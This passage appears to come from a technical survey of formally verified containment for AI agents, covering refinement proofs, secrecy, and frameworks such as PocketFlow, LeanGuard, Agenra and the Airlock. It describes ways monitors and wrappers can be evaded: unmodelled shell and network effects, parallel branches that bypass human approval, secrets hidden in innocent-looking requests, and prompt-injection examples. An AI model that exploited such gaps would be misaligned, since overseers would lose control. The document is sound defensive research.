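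Each system also has a policy Π(s, a, e, s′), a condition on a single step that can refer to the state before the step, the action, the event and the state after. The specification's policy, Π_M, requires that every read is under `/work`, every call is to `search` or `lint`, and `n` never exceeds 3. The wrapper's policy, Π_I, expresses the same limits in the wrapper's terms, so it requires that `left` never falls below 0.

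### The three conditions

The mechanism refines the specification if there are relations R and Q that meet these conditions:

- R1 (initial states): R pairs the initial state of the specification with the initial state of the mechanism.
- R2 (step simulation): for every pair of states (s_M, s_I) in R and every step s_I —a/e_I→ s_I′ of the mechanism, the specification has a step s_M —a/e_M→ s_M′ with the same action, where (s_M′, s_I′) is in R and (e_M, e_I) is in Q.
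- R3 (safety preservation): for every pair of steps that match in this way, if the specification's step satisfies Π_M, the mechanism's step satisfies Π_I.

The wrapper meets R1 because 0 + 3 = 3. R2 must hold for any n and left that add up to 3. The wrapper opens a file only if the path is under `/work` and left is above 0. In that case n is below 3, so the specification permits the read. Afterwards n is one higher and left is one lower, so they still add up to 3. The same reasoning covers tool calls. If the wrapper returns an error, the specification allows a refusal, and neither number changes. R3 holds because the paths and tools are the same in the wrapper and the specification, and when n and left add up to 3, n is at most 3 exactly when left is at least 0.

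A mistake in the wrapper would make this argument fail at a specific point. Suppose the wrapper could open a file whenever left was at least 0. With left at 0, it could open a fourth file and reduce left to −1. The specification's corresponding state is n = 3, where only a refusal is possible, so no step matches and R2 fails.

R3 protects against a careless choice of Q. If Q also paired "no effect" with opening any file, a wrapper could read the user's saved passwords without changing `left`, and the specification could match that step with a refusal. R2 would still hold, but R3 would fail because the refusal satisfies Π_M while the read violates Π_I.

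Proofs for larger mechanisms usually need invariants, because R2 applies to every pair of states in R, including pairs that no run reaches. If the wrapper stored a log of permitted calls in addition to the counter left, the proof might fail at an impossible state where left is 2 and the log holds three calls. We can exclude such states by first proving an invariant, that left and the length of the log add up to 3, and then considering only states that satisfy it. Lynch and Vaandrager remark that practical simulation proofs almost always begin with invariants. The proof by Moon and Varshney uses several, including one that relates the length of the recorded history to the step count.

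### Five proposed actions

The table shows the wrapper handling the five attempts from the earlier example, with a matching step of the specification for each.

| Proposed action | Wrapper's event | left | Specification's event | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `/work/main.py` | opens the file | 3 → 2 | read | 0 → 1 |
| Call `lint` | starts `lint` | 2 → 1 | call | 1 → 2 |
| Read the user's saved passwords | returns an error | 1 → 1 | no effect | 2 → 2 |
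| Read `/work/util.py` | opens the file | 1 → 0 | read | 2 → 3 |
| Read `/work/test.py` | returns an error | 0 → 0 | no effect | 3 → 3 |

The two numbers add up to 3 before and after every step. The trace has five entries, but David and colleagues, who leave out denied events, would record three. Moon and Varshney include refusals as events with no effect so that their theorem constrains what the mechanism emits, not just what it records. If a faulty wrapper logged a refusal but opened the file anyway, an accurate model would label that step as opening the file, and the proof would have to match it to a step in the specification.

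### The soundness theorem

Moon and Varshney's theorem has two assumptions:

- A1: every step of every run of the specification satisfies Π_M, whatever actions the AI proposes.
- A2: the mechanism refines the specification, as defined by R1 to R3.

The conclusion is that every step of every run of the mechanism satisfies Π_I, again whatever the AI proposes.

For the coding agent, A1 follows from the definition of the specification and the earlier proof that a step counter of this kind never exceeds three.

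To prove the theorem, we build a run of the specification alongside any given run of the mechanism. By R1, the two runs start in a pair of states that belongs to R. By R2, the specification has a step that matches the mechanism's first step, with the same action and a corresponding event. The resulting pair of states is also in R, so R2 applies again to the next step, and so on through the whole run. The two runs therefore have the same sequence of actions. By A1, each step of the specification's run satisfies Π_M, so by R3, each step of the mechanism's run satisfies Π_I. The right-hand columns of the table show this construction for one run.

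The construction goes forwards, so it has to choose each step of the specification without information about later steps, and the choice can turn out to be wrong. Abadi and Lamport describe two systems that each display ten arbitrary values. One chooses all ten before it displays any, and the other chooses each value as it displays it. An observer can't tell them apart. But if the system that chooses early is the specification, its matching run must fix all ten values before the implementation has chosen the last nine, and some may differ from the values the implementation later displays. Abadi and Lamport solve this by adding to the implementation a prophecy variable, which represents its future choices without affecting its visible behaviour. Lynch and Vaandrager's backward simulation, which matches steps starting from their end states, serves a similar purpose.

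The coding agent's specification avoids the difficulty because its current state and the next event always determine its next state. A read or call adds one to n, and a refusal changes nothing. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that for such specifications, a forward simulation exists whenever the specification allows every finite trace of the mechanism. So if no forward simulation exists, the mechanism can produce a finite trace that the specification forbids.

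### Arbitrary actions

The theorem covers the AI's choices through the statement havoc(x), which lecture slides from EPFL define as giving the variable x an arbitrary value and leaving the other variables unchanged. Moon and Varshney treat the AI's next action as x.

Moon and Varshney also model a particular AI controlling the agent as an oracle, which can be any function from the history of the run to the next action. If the AI chooses at random, fixing the outcomes of its random choices gives such a function. As in the enforcement theorem for contracts, the AI's ability and intentions affect only which sequence of actions occurs, and the proof covers every sequence.

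An interface with only ten actions would allow 100,000 sequences of five. R2 covers all of them because it applies to every possible action in every state.

Moon and Varshney argue that training methods, by contrast, can at best support claims about a given distribution of inputs. But a proof with havoc can't establish anything that depends on what the model outputs, such as whether its summary of a file is accurate.

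The real model returns text, which a parser must turn into an action. Moon and Varshney trust this parser only to return a value of the correct type. If it misread a request for `/work/main.py` as a request for `/work/util.py`, the agent would get the wrong file, but the wrapper would still check the request for `/work/util.py` against the policy. The error would make the agent less useful without letting it exceed the policy.

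### Stacking refinements

Lynch and Vaandrager prove that forward simulations compose, so one from A to B and another from B to C combine into one from A to C. Engineers can therefore divide a large gap between code and specification into smaller ones.

Suppose the wrapper that stores `left` is a design, and the actual code stores only a log of permitted calls. One proof connects the specification to the design through `n + left = 3`. Another connects the design to the code by requiring `left` and the length of the log to add up to 3. Together they imply that `n` equals the length of the log. After the agent has read `/work/main.py` and called `lint`, the log has two entries, `left` is 1 and `n` is 2.

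*IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2015) used stacked refinements to verify systems that run on several machines, and Moon and Varshney follow its style of proof. *IronFleet* explains the method with a lock that only one machine may hold at a time. The specification is a list of the machines that have held the lock, in order. In the layer below, a protocol describes how machines pass the lock to each other in messages. The proof that the protocol refines the specification relies on the invariant that either exactly one machine holds the lock or exactly one message in transit carries it.

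The code that implements the protocol has to handle details that the protocol ignores, such as the maximum size of integers and the conversion of messages to bytes and back. A separate proof shows that the code refines the protocol. Composing the two proofs connects the code directly to the list of lock holders, so people can learn what the code guarantees without studying the protocol.

Several mechanisms, such as a wrapper, a system-call filter and a kernel, can also refine the same specification, each with its own proof and its own versions of R and Q. If engineers replace the filter, they need a new proof for it, but the wrapper's proof remains valid. They have to recheck every proof if they change the specification.

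Moon and Varshney's definition fits a wrapper better than a filter, because it requires the mechanism and the specification to share the same actions and match step for step. A filter receives system calls, and a single call to `lint` may produce dozens of them. Lynch and Vaandrager's definition allows one step of the mechanism to correspond to several steps of the specification, or to none if the mechanism's step has no visible event. A proof for the filter could match the system call that starts `lint` with the event "call `lint`", and treat the program's routine reads of its own files as internal steps. The simulation would not show that those reads are harmless, because it takes the event mapping as given.

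*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) uses a flexible refinement condition. Each accepted step of an implementation must correspond to accepted steps of the formal model or leave the model's state unchanged. If the initial states also match, the invariants proved for the model hold in every state the implementation can reach. The paper presents this condition as an obligation for assessing implementations and does not claim a proof for unexamined production systems.

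### From the model to the deployed system

The soundness theorem is about a transition system that describes the wrapper, not the wrapper running on a computer. Moon and Varshney connect the two with a corollary, which states that if the transition system has an event for every externally visible effect of the deployed system, then every such effect satisfies Π_I, whatever the AI does.

The extra condition is complete mediation with a correct event mapping, as in the Effect Observability Assumption of David and colleagues. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also assumes complete mediation and sound abstraction to prove its main safety result for agents that set themselves new goals during a task. Three separate frameworks need this condition because a theorem about events cannot constrain an effect that has no corresponding event.

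The condition depends on what else the agent can reach on the machine, so a proof of the wrapper's logic can't establish it. For the coding agent, the corollary no longer applies if `lint` opens a network connection, because the wrapper has no event for that. Moon and Varshney list other routes around the verified interface, including direct calls to Python, libraries written in other languages, and any file or network access the process already has. They recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, which can limit the damage from such routes.

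### Where a failure can still arise

Moon and Varshney attribute any remaining safety failure to one of three causes. The easiest to detect is a refinement proof that fails. For the wrapper that allowed a fourth file, Dafny would report that it could not verify the step, so the developers would know before deployment. They could still miss the problem if somebody had set the checker to assume the missing step, which proof tools generally allow so that people can finish a proof in stages. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for agent permissions with a core verified in Lean, guards against this with an audit that rejects unfinished proofs and additional axioms. A failed proof does not mean that the mechanism is unsafe, because the developers may have chosen the wrong relation or missed an invariant, or the solver may have stopped before finding a proof.

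An effect can also fall outside the model, as the network connection from `lint` does. The proof is still valid and every recorded event is permitted, but the checker gives no warning of the extra effect because it never examines the deployed machine. *Agenra* lists hidden effects, the declarations of what each tool does, and the compiler among the things its proofs do not cover. Its proofs about the running system also assume that calls run one at a time, so they exclude overlapping operations. Developers have to look for such gaps by examining the deployment itself, and then either block the extra route or add it to the model and extend the proof.

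Finally, the policy may omit something its author meant. Suppose the project's owner keeps a password in `/work/.env` and never intended the agent to see it. The policy permits reads anywhere under `/work`, so the wrapper lets the agent read the password, and R1, R2 and R3 all hold. A policy can also contain the right rule in a form that rules nothing out. One specification that a language model wrote for the PocketFlow experiment required every recorded tool call to be on the approved list. Dafny verified this rule, but it was true only because the specification never recorded any tool calls.

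## Guarantees that a refinement proof does not carry

A refinement proof shows that the specification allows every trace the mechanism can produce, so limits such as keeping reads under `/work` carry over from the specification to the mechanism. Secrecy doesn't carry over, because a mechanism can leak a secret even when the specification it refines does not.

### The refinement paradox

Suppose a system holds a secret bit h and displays an output bit o. The specification allows either output for either value of the secret, so the permitted traces, written as pairs (h, o), are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Someone who sees the output can't rule out either value of h.

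A program that displays h has only the traces (0, 0) and (1, 1). The specification permits both, so the program refines it, but anyone who sees the output learns the secret. Researchers call this the refinement paradox. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) illustrates it with a system that may output 0, 1 or the secret bit, and a refinement that always outputs the secret.

The coding agent's wrapper could leak in the same way, because its specification permits a refusal at any step. Suppose the wrapper holds a password for logging in to a service on the agent's behalf, and it refuses the agent's first request exactly when the first bit of the password is 1. Each refusal matches a permitted step, so R1, R2 and R3 all hold. But if the first request is one that would otherwise be allowed, the agent learns the bit from whether the request succeeds.

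McLean (1994) points out in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* that removing behaviour is enough to cause such leaks, even if the implementation adds no details. The system could already produce the same output before the removal, but the output carried no information only because the system could have displayed something else.

McLean also shows that no list of secure traces can define secrecy. Suppose a system were secure exactly when all its traces were on some list. A system that can produce every trace is secure, because whatever a public user sees is compatible with every secret input, so the list would have to contain every trace. Every system would then be secure, including one that repeats each secret input to the public user.

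### Properties of sets of runs

Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on single runs a trace property. One of their examples forbids writing to the network after reading a file, much like the Dogwood rule about customer data. We can check this condition by examining each run separately. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs a system can produce. Noninterference is a hyperproperty. So is a limit on the average response time over all runs, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

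Refinement removes traces, so it preserves any hyperproperty that removing traces can never break. Clarkson and Schneider call such hyperproperties subset-closed and show that they are exactly the ones that refinement preserves. A limit on average response time is not subset-closed, because a refinement could remove all the fast traces and raise the average.

Only some definitions of secrecy are subset-closed. Generalized noninterference requires that for any two runs, the system has a run with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. The four-trace specification satisfies this. For example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) require the run (0, 1), which the specification includes. The program that displays h lacks that run, so it fails. Observational determinism requires instead that any two runs that look the same to a public user at the start continue to look the same. Removing runs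 can't create a pair that breaks this rule, so observational determinism is subset-closed, but the four-trace specification doesn't satisfy it because its output can vary.

According to Lamport and Schneider's *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (2021), a hyperproperty survives refinement if its definition only places conditions on all runs. If it also requires some further run to exist, a refinement may remove that run.

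Even a property that passes this test can lose its value through another abstraction gap, which arises when the mechanism contains more detail than the specification. In an example from Lamport and Schneider, the specification describes characters on a screen and the implementation describes pixels. A secrecy property proved for the characters still holds for the characters that the pixels represent. But two sets of pixels may represent the same characters, and the difference between them could carry a secret.

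Two finite traces are enough to expose a violation of observational determinism, so engineers can model two copies of the system running side by side, with the same public data but different secrets, and prove the invariant that their public outputs agree. This technique is called self-composition. The proof fails for the program that displays h, because copies with secrets 0 and 1 display different bits. It succeeds for a program that always displays 0. Lamport and Schneider use self-composition to check hyperproperties with the existing tools for TLA+, a specification language used in industry.

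### Removing choices from the specification

One way to avoid the paradox is to remove any choice that an implementation could use to reveal a secret. Toby Murray and colleagues did this in 2013 when they proved that the seL4 kernel controls the flow of information between partitions, which are groups of programs with their own memory. *seL4* explains that they proved the property for the kernel's abstract specification, and that an earlier refinement proof extended it to the C code. They estimate that this took about a tenth of the effort of proving it directly for the code.

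The property compares two possible states of the system that are the same for some partition p, for the scheduler, and for every partition that may send information to p. Everything else can differ, including the contents of partitions that are secret from p. After the same number of steps from each state, p must still be the same in both.

Refinement preserves security under this definition because the definition lets the specification leave open only choices whose outcomes user programs can't see. In several places, the original specification left open a choice that programs could see, and the C code settled it using internal data that the specification didn't mention. Each of these showed up in the information-flow proof as a possible leak. The team added the missing details to the specification and then repaired the refinement proof. This work took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months,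 almost as much as the 26 spent on the information-flow proof.

The proof also revealed leaks already in the specification. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a partition that gave up its own reference might detect whether another partition still held one. The team prevented this by requiring that a spare copy of every reference that crosses a partition boundary be kept where no partition can delete it. All interrupts except the timer's must also be switched off, so device drivers have to keep checking their devices for new data.

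The seL4 proof does not cover leakage through timing, and it could miss leakage through storage that the kernel never reads. If engineers moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them between partitions, one partition could read what another had left there. The proof might still hold, because its model of the hardware would not include those registers.

### Refinement that preserves secrecy

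One can also leave the choices in the specification and change what counts as a refinement. *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) adopts a solution of this kind, due to Morgan, in a security framework for the proof assistant Isabelle. For each outcome, the model records the set of secret values that an observer can't rule out. A refinement may enlarge this set but not shrink it.

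In the one-bit example, an observer who sees the output 0 under the specification can't rule out either secret, so the set is {0, 1}. Under the program that displays h, the set is {0}, so the program is not a refinement in this stricter sense. A program that always displays 0 leaves the set at {0, 1}, so it is a refinement in this sense. Both programs are refinements in the ordinary sense.

Monitors for agents tend to replace secrecy with a cruder, stricter rule about single runs. If a script reads one file and later writes another, *Tether* treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if the script copied nothing. A ban on uploading any file that might contain sensitive data is then a safety property, which a monitor can enforce. This rule also blocks some harmless work. In tests on two sets of coding tasks, *Tether* blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs whose actions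 it could trace.

### Mechanisms that block too much

A containment proof by itself does not show that the agent can do its job. A wrapper that answered every request with an error would refine the coding agent's specification, because the specification always permits a refusal and the step count would stay at zero. Similarly, a monitor that denied every event would satisfy any contract, because the empty trace satisfies every contract.

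To exclude such mechanisms, David and colleagues follow Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) and require two properties of a monitor. Let B be the set of acceptable traces, P the sequence of events the agent attempts, and Run(P) the resulting trace.

- Soundness: Run(P) is in B for every P.
- Transparency: if P is in B, then Run(P) = P.

The monitor that denies everything is sound but not transparent, because it turns a permitted read of `/work/main.py` into an empty trace. The contract monitor is both sound and transparent. If P satisfies the contract, every event in P is admissible after the events before it, so the monitor allows them all.

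Transparency protects an agent only until it first attempts something forbidden. In the earlier run of five attempts, a transparent monitor must allow the read of `/work/main.py` and the call to `lint`. Once the agent tries to read the saved passwords, the monitor may refuse everything else. Schneider's monitors, which stop the program at the first violation, are transparent in this sense. The contract monitor lets the agent continue, which is more useful but which transparency does not require.

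A refinement proof shows that every trace the mechanism produces is permitted. It doesn't establish transparency, which means that the mechanism lets permitted traces through, so engineers have to prove transparency separately.

### Liveness

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. More precisely, any finite trace can be extended to one that satisfies it. David and colleagues give the example that a security-testing agent will eventually find a vulnerability. As with the earlier example of an agent that eventually finishes its task, no single event violates the property, so the monitor has no violation to block. Blocking also only removes events, so it cannot supply one that the agent has not produced.

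Refinement can preserve liveness, the property that something good eventually happens. If it happens in every complete run that the specification permits, it also happens in every complete run of a mechanism that refines the specification. But a containment specification usually permits a run in which the mechanism refuses everything, so proving that a mechanism refines it does not guarantee progress.

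*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes more powerful monitors, which can insert or suppress actions as well as stop the program. Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a receipt. A payment on its own doesn't satisfy the rule, but a receipt could still come. The monitor could hold the payment until the agent issues the receipt and then release both, or it could issue the receipt itself. Holding an action back works only if the agent can continue without its result, which rules out most file reads. Neither method can ensure that the agent finds a vulnerability, since the monitor can't find one on the agent's behalf.

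### The observation boundary

A monitor also can't enforce a distinction that it can't observe. Suppose the web-testing agent sends two requests to api.example.com with the same port, method and size. One contains an ordinary search term, and the other contains a stolen password disguised as one. The contract's event record has no field for the content, so the two events differ only in the time of the request.

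David and colleagues consider monitors that only allow or block, and whose decisions depend only on the observable parts of events. Such a monitor cannot enforce a rule that accepts one sequence of attempts, P, and rejects another, Q, when both have the same observable parts. Because P is acceptable, transparency requires the monitor to allow all of it. The monitor must then allow all of Q as well, since its decisions depend only on what it observes. But soundness requires everything it allows to be acceptable, so it cannot allow Q under this rule.

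David and colleagues also state a more general theorem, that a monitor can enforce a set of acceptable traces exactly when the set is a safety property and never separates traces that look the same. However, the theorem's user must first prove that any set the monitor enforces has both features, and that the monitor enforces any set that has them. Lean has checked that the theorem follows from these two claims, but that step is immediate, so the user still has most of the work to do.

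No single monitor can satisfy the second obligation for every suitable set. For example, the coding agent's monitor doesn't enforce the web-testing contract, although that contract has both features. David and colleagues note that meeting this obligation usually means building a monitor for the particular set. The argument about P and Q doesn't depend on either obligation.

Operators can extend what a contract covers by recording more. For example, if events included the content of requests, a contract could refer to it, although an agent might still encode a secret in text that looks innocent. David and colleagues leave content checks to a separate layer that examines tool calls for suspicious material. They offer no guarantee for that layer and don't measure how well it works.

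Recording more about each effect does not reveal intent, so a monitor that observes only effects has to treat a helpful agent and a malicious one alike if they make exactly the same requests. *Tether* likewise excludes attacks that break no rule about the flow of data, on the grounds that no formal guardrail could stop them without also making the agent less useful.

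## Tool wrappers and agent frameworks

A tool wrapper works in the same terms as the policy, but proofs at this layer are new. Moon and Varshney believe that their verification of PocketFlow is the first deductive proof about an agent framework. According to *Governed MCP* (2026), the specification of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, does not require the program that runs an agent to perform any safety check before it calls a tool.

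### The PocketFlow proof

PocketFlow represents an agent as a graph. Each node does one job, such as querying the model or reading a file, and produces a label. The framework then follows the edge with that label to the next node. LangChain and other large frameworks have a similar loop, but PocketFlow is only about 100 lines long, which makes it a convenient first target.

In the verified version, the model can affect the loop only by returning a value of a type called `Action`, which has four variants. Dafny proves three invariants about what the loop records, whatever sequence of actions the model returns:

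- Every recorded read has a path that starts with the workspace root.
- Every recorded tool call names a tool on the approved list.
- The step count never exceeds its limit.

The first invariant tests the text of the path, but a path that starts with `/work` can lead to a file outside that folder.

The proof connects three descriptions of the loop, from most to least abstract: a specification, a state machine that describes how the loop operates, and executable Dafny code. Moon and Varshney prove by forward simulation that the state machine refines the specification, and contracts tie each Dafny method to the state machine. Dafny then compiles the code to Python. The proof represents the model as a method without a body, which becomes a call to a short piece of Python that fetches an action from whatever model the developer has connected.

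### Specifications written by language models

Moon and Varshney built a seven-phase pipeline in which, for each workflow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the code and Claude Opus 4.7 writes the specification, the state machine and the proof.

A model that has read the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code does, and the code would satisfy it even if the code were unsafe. To prevent this, the pipeline gives the step that derives the safety property a description of the interface and a template for the property, but not the implementation. The pipeline then locks the property, so a later step that reads the code to model it can't weaken the property to make the proof easier.

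A locked property can still be useless, so each specification must pass three gates before the final proof attempt:

1. Resolution: Dafny must be able to parse and type-check the files within thirty seconds.
2. Vacuity: the pipeline makes a copy of the proof file in which the main invariant requires almost nothing and the lemmas have no proofs. Dafny must reject this copy. If Dafny accepts it, the specification is too weak to need a real proof.
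3. Discrimination: a language model inserts a plausible modelling error into the proof file, and Dafny must reject the result.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times on two workflows, with and without the barrier. One workflow was an agent that reads files, and the other was an agent that retrieves documents to help it answer questions. Every path through both workflows passed all three gates, and Dafny proved every final obligation in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Runs without the barrier used 25–56% more tokens than runs with it, because the step that derives the property also had to read the code.

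### A condition that was always true

The specification mentioned earlier, whose rule about tool calls excluded nothing, passed all three gates. It described the document-retrieving agent, which keeps a list of the documents it has read and may read only approved ones. The property template had fields for file paths, tool calls and steps, but none for documents.

With the barrier in place, the language model adapted the template by recording each document as a tool call and requiring it to be on the list of approved tools. The names are misleading, but the resulting condition does limit which documents the agent can read. Without the barrier, the language model had access to code that distinguished documents from tool calls, so it left the list of tool calls unchanged at every step. Because that list was always empty, the condition on tool calls held in every reachable state, even if the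 agent had read an unapproved document.

The vacuity gate missed this because it tests the proof as a whole. When the main invariant is removed, the proof fails in the parts about the loop's own bookkeeping, such as the step count. That failure is no evidence that the condition on tool calls restricts anything. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that each safety condition applies to something in at least one reachable state. For the coding agent, this would mean finding a permitted run that records a file read and a tool call. The experiment covers only two workflows, so it can't show how often vacuous conditions arise, but it shows that a specification can pass mutation tests and still omit the effect that matters most.

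*Tether* also uses a language model as a prover, but starts from a user-written policy and the invariants it is meant to satisfy. The language model tries to prove in Lean, by induction on the trace, that the policy maintains an invariant over runs of any length, and proposes a counterexample if it fails. In one use, the invariant is that secret data never reaches the agent's context (the text its model receives). The prover cannot replace this invariant with an easier one, though the user could still specify the wrong one.

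### The state machine and the running Python

The PocketFlow theorem covers the state machine, not the Python that Dafny's compiler produces. Moon and Varshney tested that Python on mixed sequences of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. The state machine also omits concurrency, timing and hardware, so the theorem can't rule out failures that arise from them.

Concurrency can undermine human approval in agent frameworks. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the controls that let a person approve, cancel or time out an agent's actions in six frameworks. Five of them can pause for approval before an action, but in all five the pause stopped only one branch of the run, so an action in a parallel branch could take effect before the person had decided. Developers had reason to assume that a pause covered the whole run.

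Khan's repair is a separate gate that holds every effect until the decision arrives. Khan verified a model of the gate's core and compared it with the Rust code over 12 million operations, finding no differences. Khan calls this comparison evidence of refinement, not a machine-checked proof of it. The repair also assumes complete mediation, because the gate can hold only the effects that pass through it.

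### One general shell tool

The PocketFlow guarantee also depends on how much a single action can do. Suppose a developer adds `shell`, a tool that runs any command, to the coding agent's approved list. All three invariants still hold, but the agent can now use `shell` to write files or open network connections, and the wrapper records each command as one approved tool call. The agent can also read files outside `/work`, because a command that prints a file produces no read event. The step limit still applies, but a single step can now include any number of effects.

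The proof is valid in both cases, but with `shell` on the list it rules out little that anyone would worry about. *Kairos* (2026) similarly points out that monitors that check tool calls observe only the actions an agent declares. Its own monitor works at a lower level, where input and output cross the boundary of an isolated environment.

Moon and Varshney recommend narrow actions, such as "read this file", instead of general ones. This advice is hard to apply to coding agents, because much of their usefulness comes from the shell. A framework with many narrow actions also needs a longer proof, and Moon and Varshney have not yet tried their method on an interface with dozens of such actions.

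If a tool is a fixed script, analysing it in advance can catch some of what the wrapper misses. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies this idea to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. A static analysis estimates every kind of effect a script could have and compares the result with the effects the skill declares. If `lint` were such a script, the analysis could detect an undeclared network connection before the agent ran it. Type checks cover the model's tool calls, on the assumption that the model may request anything the interface can express. A solver also searches for violations in short runs, where ten declared capabilities and eight calls give about 210 million possible sequences.

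The analysis, like any conservative certifier, must treat code it can't resolve as capable of any effect, so it helps little with a script that runs whatever command the agent supplies.

### LeanGuard: checking calls against trusted records

The PocketFlow policy needs only a path, a tool name and a counter. Many rules for business agents depend on facts stored elsewhere, such as whether an order belongs to the customer asking about it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a wrapper that checks each tool call against a journal of earlier events and a snapshot of the backend, the system that holds the company's records.

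In one example, a shop's agent is arranging an exchange when it reads a planted instruction to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard denies the tool call because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card is not on the customer's account. The attacker also wrote in the planted text that the customer had already approved, but LeanGuard does not accept text from tool outputs as evidence.

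LeanGuard allows a call if it meets four conditions:

- At least one rule permits it.
- Every applicable requirement holds.
- No applicable rule forbids it.
- The evaluation produces no errors.

The condition about errors matters when data is missing. Suppose a rule allows a call only if the order has not been cancelled, but the database has no status for that order. A carelessly written evaluator might treat the order as not cancelled and allow the call. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and denies the call. LeanGuard's rules, like Dogwood's, can also refer to the history of a run, for example to require that the agent has looked up a booking before cancelling it.

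Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of their policy language in temporal logic, separately from the program that evaluates policies. They then prove in Lean that the program's decision agrees with this definition for every policy and history. The guarantee still depends on the adapter that takes the snapshots, on complete mediation, and on the policy itself. For one benchmark, a language model drafted rules from written company policies and people corrected them. The result was 45 rules for 43 tools.

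That benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service. Across five Qwen models, agents without LeanGuard carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and agents with it carried out none. The zero follows from the theorem, because the same policy both blocks calls and defines a violation. The largest of the five models judged the runs, including its own, against the original written policies. It flagged 9.7% of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5% of runs in which LeanGuard explained its denials to the agent. An audit of the runs still flagged with LeanGuard found mistakes by the judge, but also requirements missing from the Lean policy and incorrect records of customer confirmation. The proof assumes that the policy is complete and that these records are correct.

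The agents completed 70.9% of tasks with LeanGuard and its explanations and 72.7% without it, a difference that is not statistically significant. Task completion fell much more on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, where Sankar and colleagues let the agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks require changes. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, the success rate on ordinary tasks stayed at about 75%, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

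LeanGuard blocks tools whose effects it can't determine, including general shell commands. On DTap, 13% of the calls it stopped used such tools. Blocking them preserves the guarantee that PocketFlow would lose with an unrestricted shell, but the agent has to work without the shell.

### Agenra: permissions that run out

*Agenra* focuses on permissions that an agent can use up. In its main example, an agent must send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. The policy requires the message body to come from a function that removes private fields and the address to come from a designated directory. A compiled Lean program checks each call and deducts it from the quota before the mail tool runs. If the tool fails, the agent cannot try again, because the first message may already have been sent.

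Quotas complicate the comparison of policies, because widening one permission can block a legitimate task as well as allow a new effect. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of file B, and a second allows a single deletion of file A. The monitor counts each call against the first matching permission with quota left. The agent can delete A and then B. If the owner widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission. The second doesn't cover B, so the agent can no longer delete B afterwards. It can, however, delete A twice, which the old policy prevented.

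*Agenra* detects lost tasks with a simulation between the old and new policies. Whenever the old policy can charge a call to some permission, the new one must be able to do so too, and the remaining quotas must stay suitably related. In a test on 51 policy changes that the researchers wrote, the checks certified all 21 that preserved every existing task and none of the 30 that did not. A certificate is evidence that the new policy is useful but not that it is safe, since raising the quota for messages to Alice preserves every task but also lets the agent send a second message.

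The Lean proofs cover the program's main functions, including how it allocates quotas and checks where an argument came from. They do not cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to Lean, or the behaviour of the tools. The proofs also assume that calls run one at a time, which Khan's results suggest developers should not take for granted.

The policy is also part of the trusted base, and its first version had a gap. It required the message to Alice to be public but did not require it to come from the report. When the researchers replayed calls recorded from live agents, that version accepted five messages with an unapproved origin. They then added the rule about the message body, which rejects all five. The new rule checks only the last function that produced the text, so an attacker's text could still pass if the agent first ran it through the function that removes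 private fields.

### Proofs supplied by the agent

LeanGuard and Agenra can enforce only rules that a program can evaluate immediately. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) removes this restriction by requiring the agent to submit, with each tool call, a Lean proof that the call respects an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock works out the statement to be proved, checks the agent's proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The approach adapts proof-carrying code, a method from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run.

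In the Airlock example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, and permits the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the statement is false and no valid proof exists. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, so it books another hotel, with a rating of 8, for 900 euros. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. That call also fails, without the Airlock having to detect that the email is an attack.

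To state what the agent must prove, let C be the contract's condition on states. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to the tool's model, a call with input i that starts in state s can pass through state s′. The agent may not know the exact state, so it has to consider every active state s that satisfies C and matches what it can see. For each one, it must prove two things:

- ∃s′ D(i, s, s′), so the model covers the call.
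- ∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)), so every state the call can reach satisfies the contract.

The second condition is vacuously true of any call for which the model lists no states, so with that condition alone, the agent could get approval for a call whose effects nobody had described. The first condition excludes such calls. The same kind of vacuous truth passed the PocketFlow gates.

The state may also change while the agent prepares its proof. The Airlock therefore runs a control routine in the meantime, and the proof must hold after any changes that a stated number of control steps could make.

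Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold as long as the contract is active, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The proof assumes that the checker is sound, that the Airlock and its control routine work as specified, and that the models of the tools include everything the tools can do. A guarantee about the world also requires that the recorded state describe the world correctly and that the contract express the protection the parties want.

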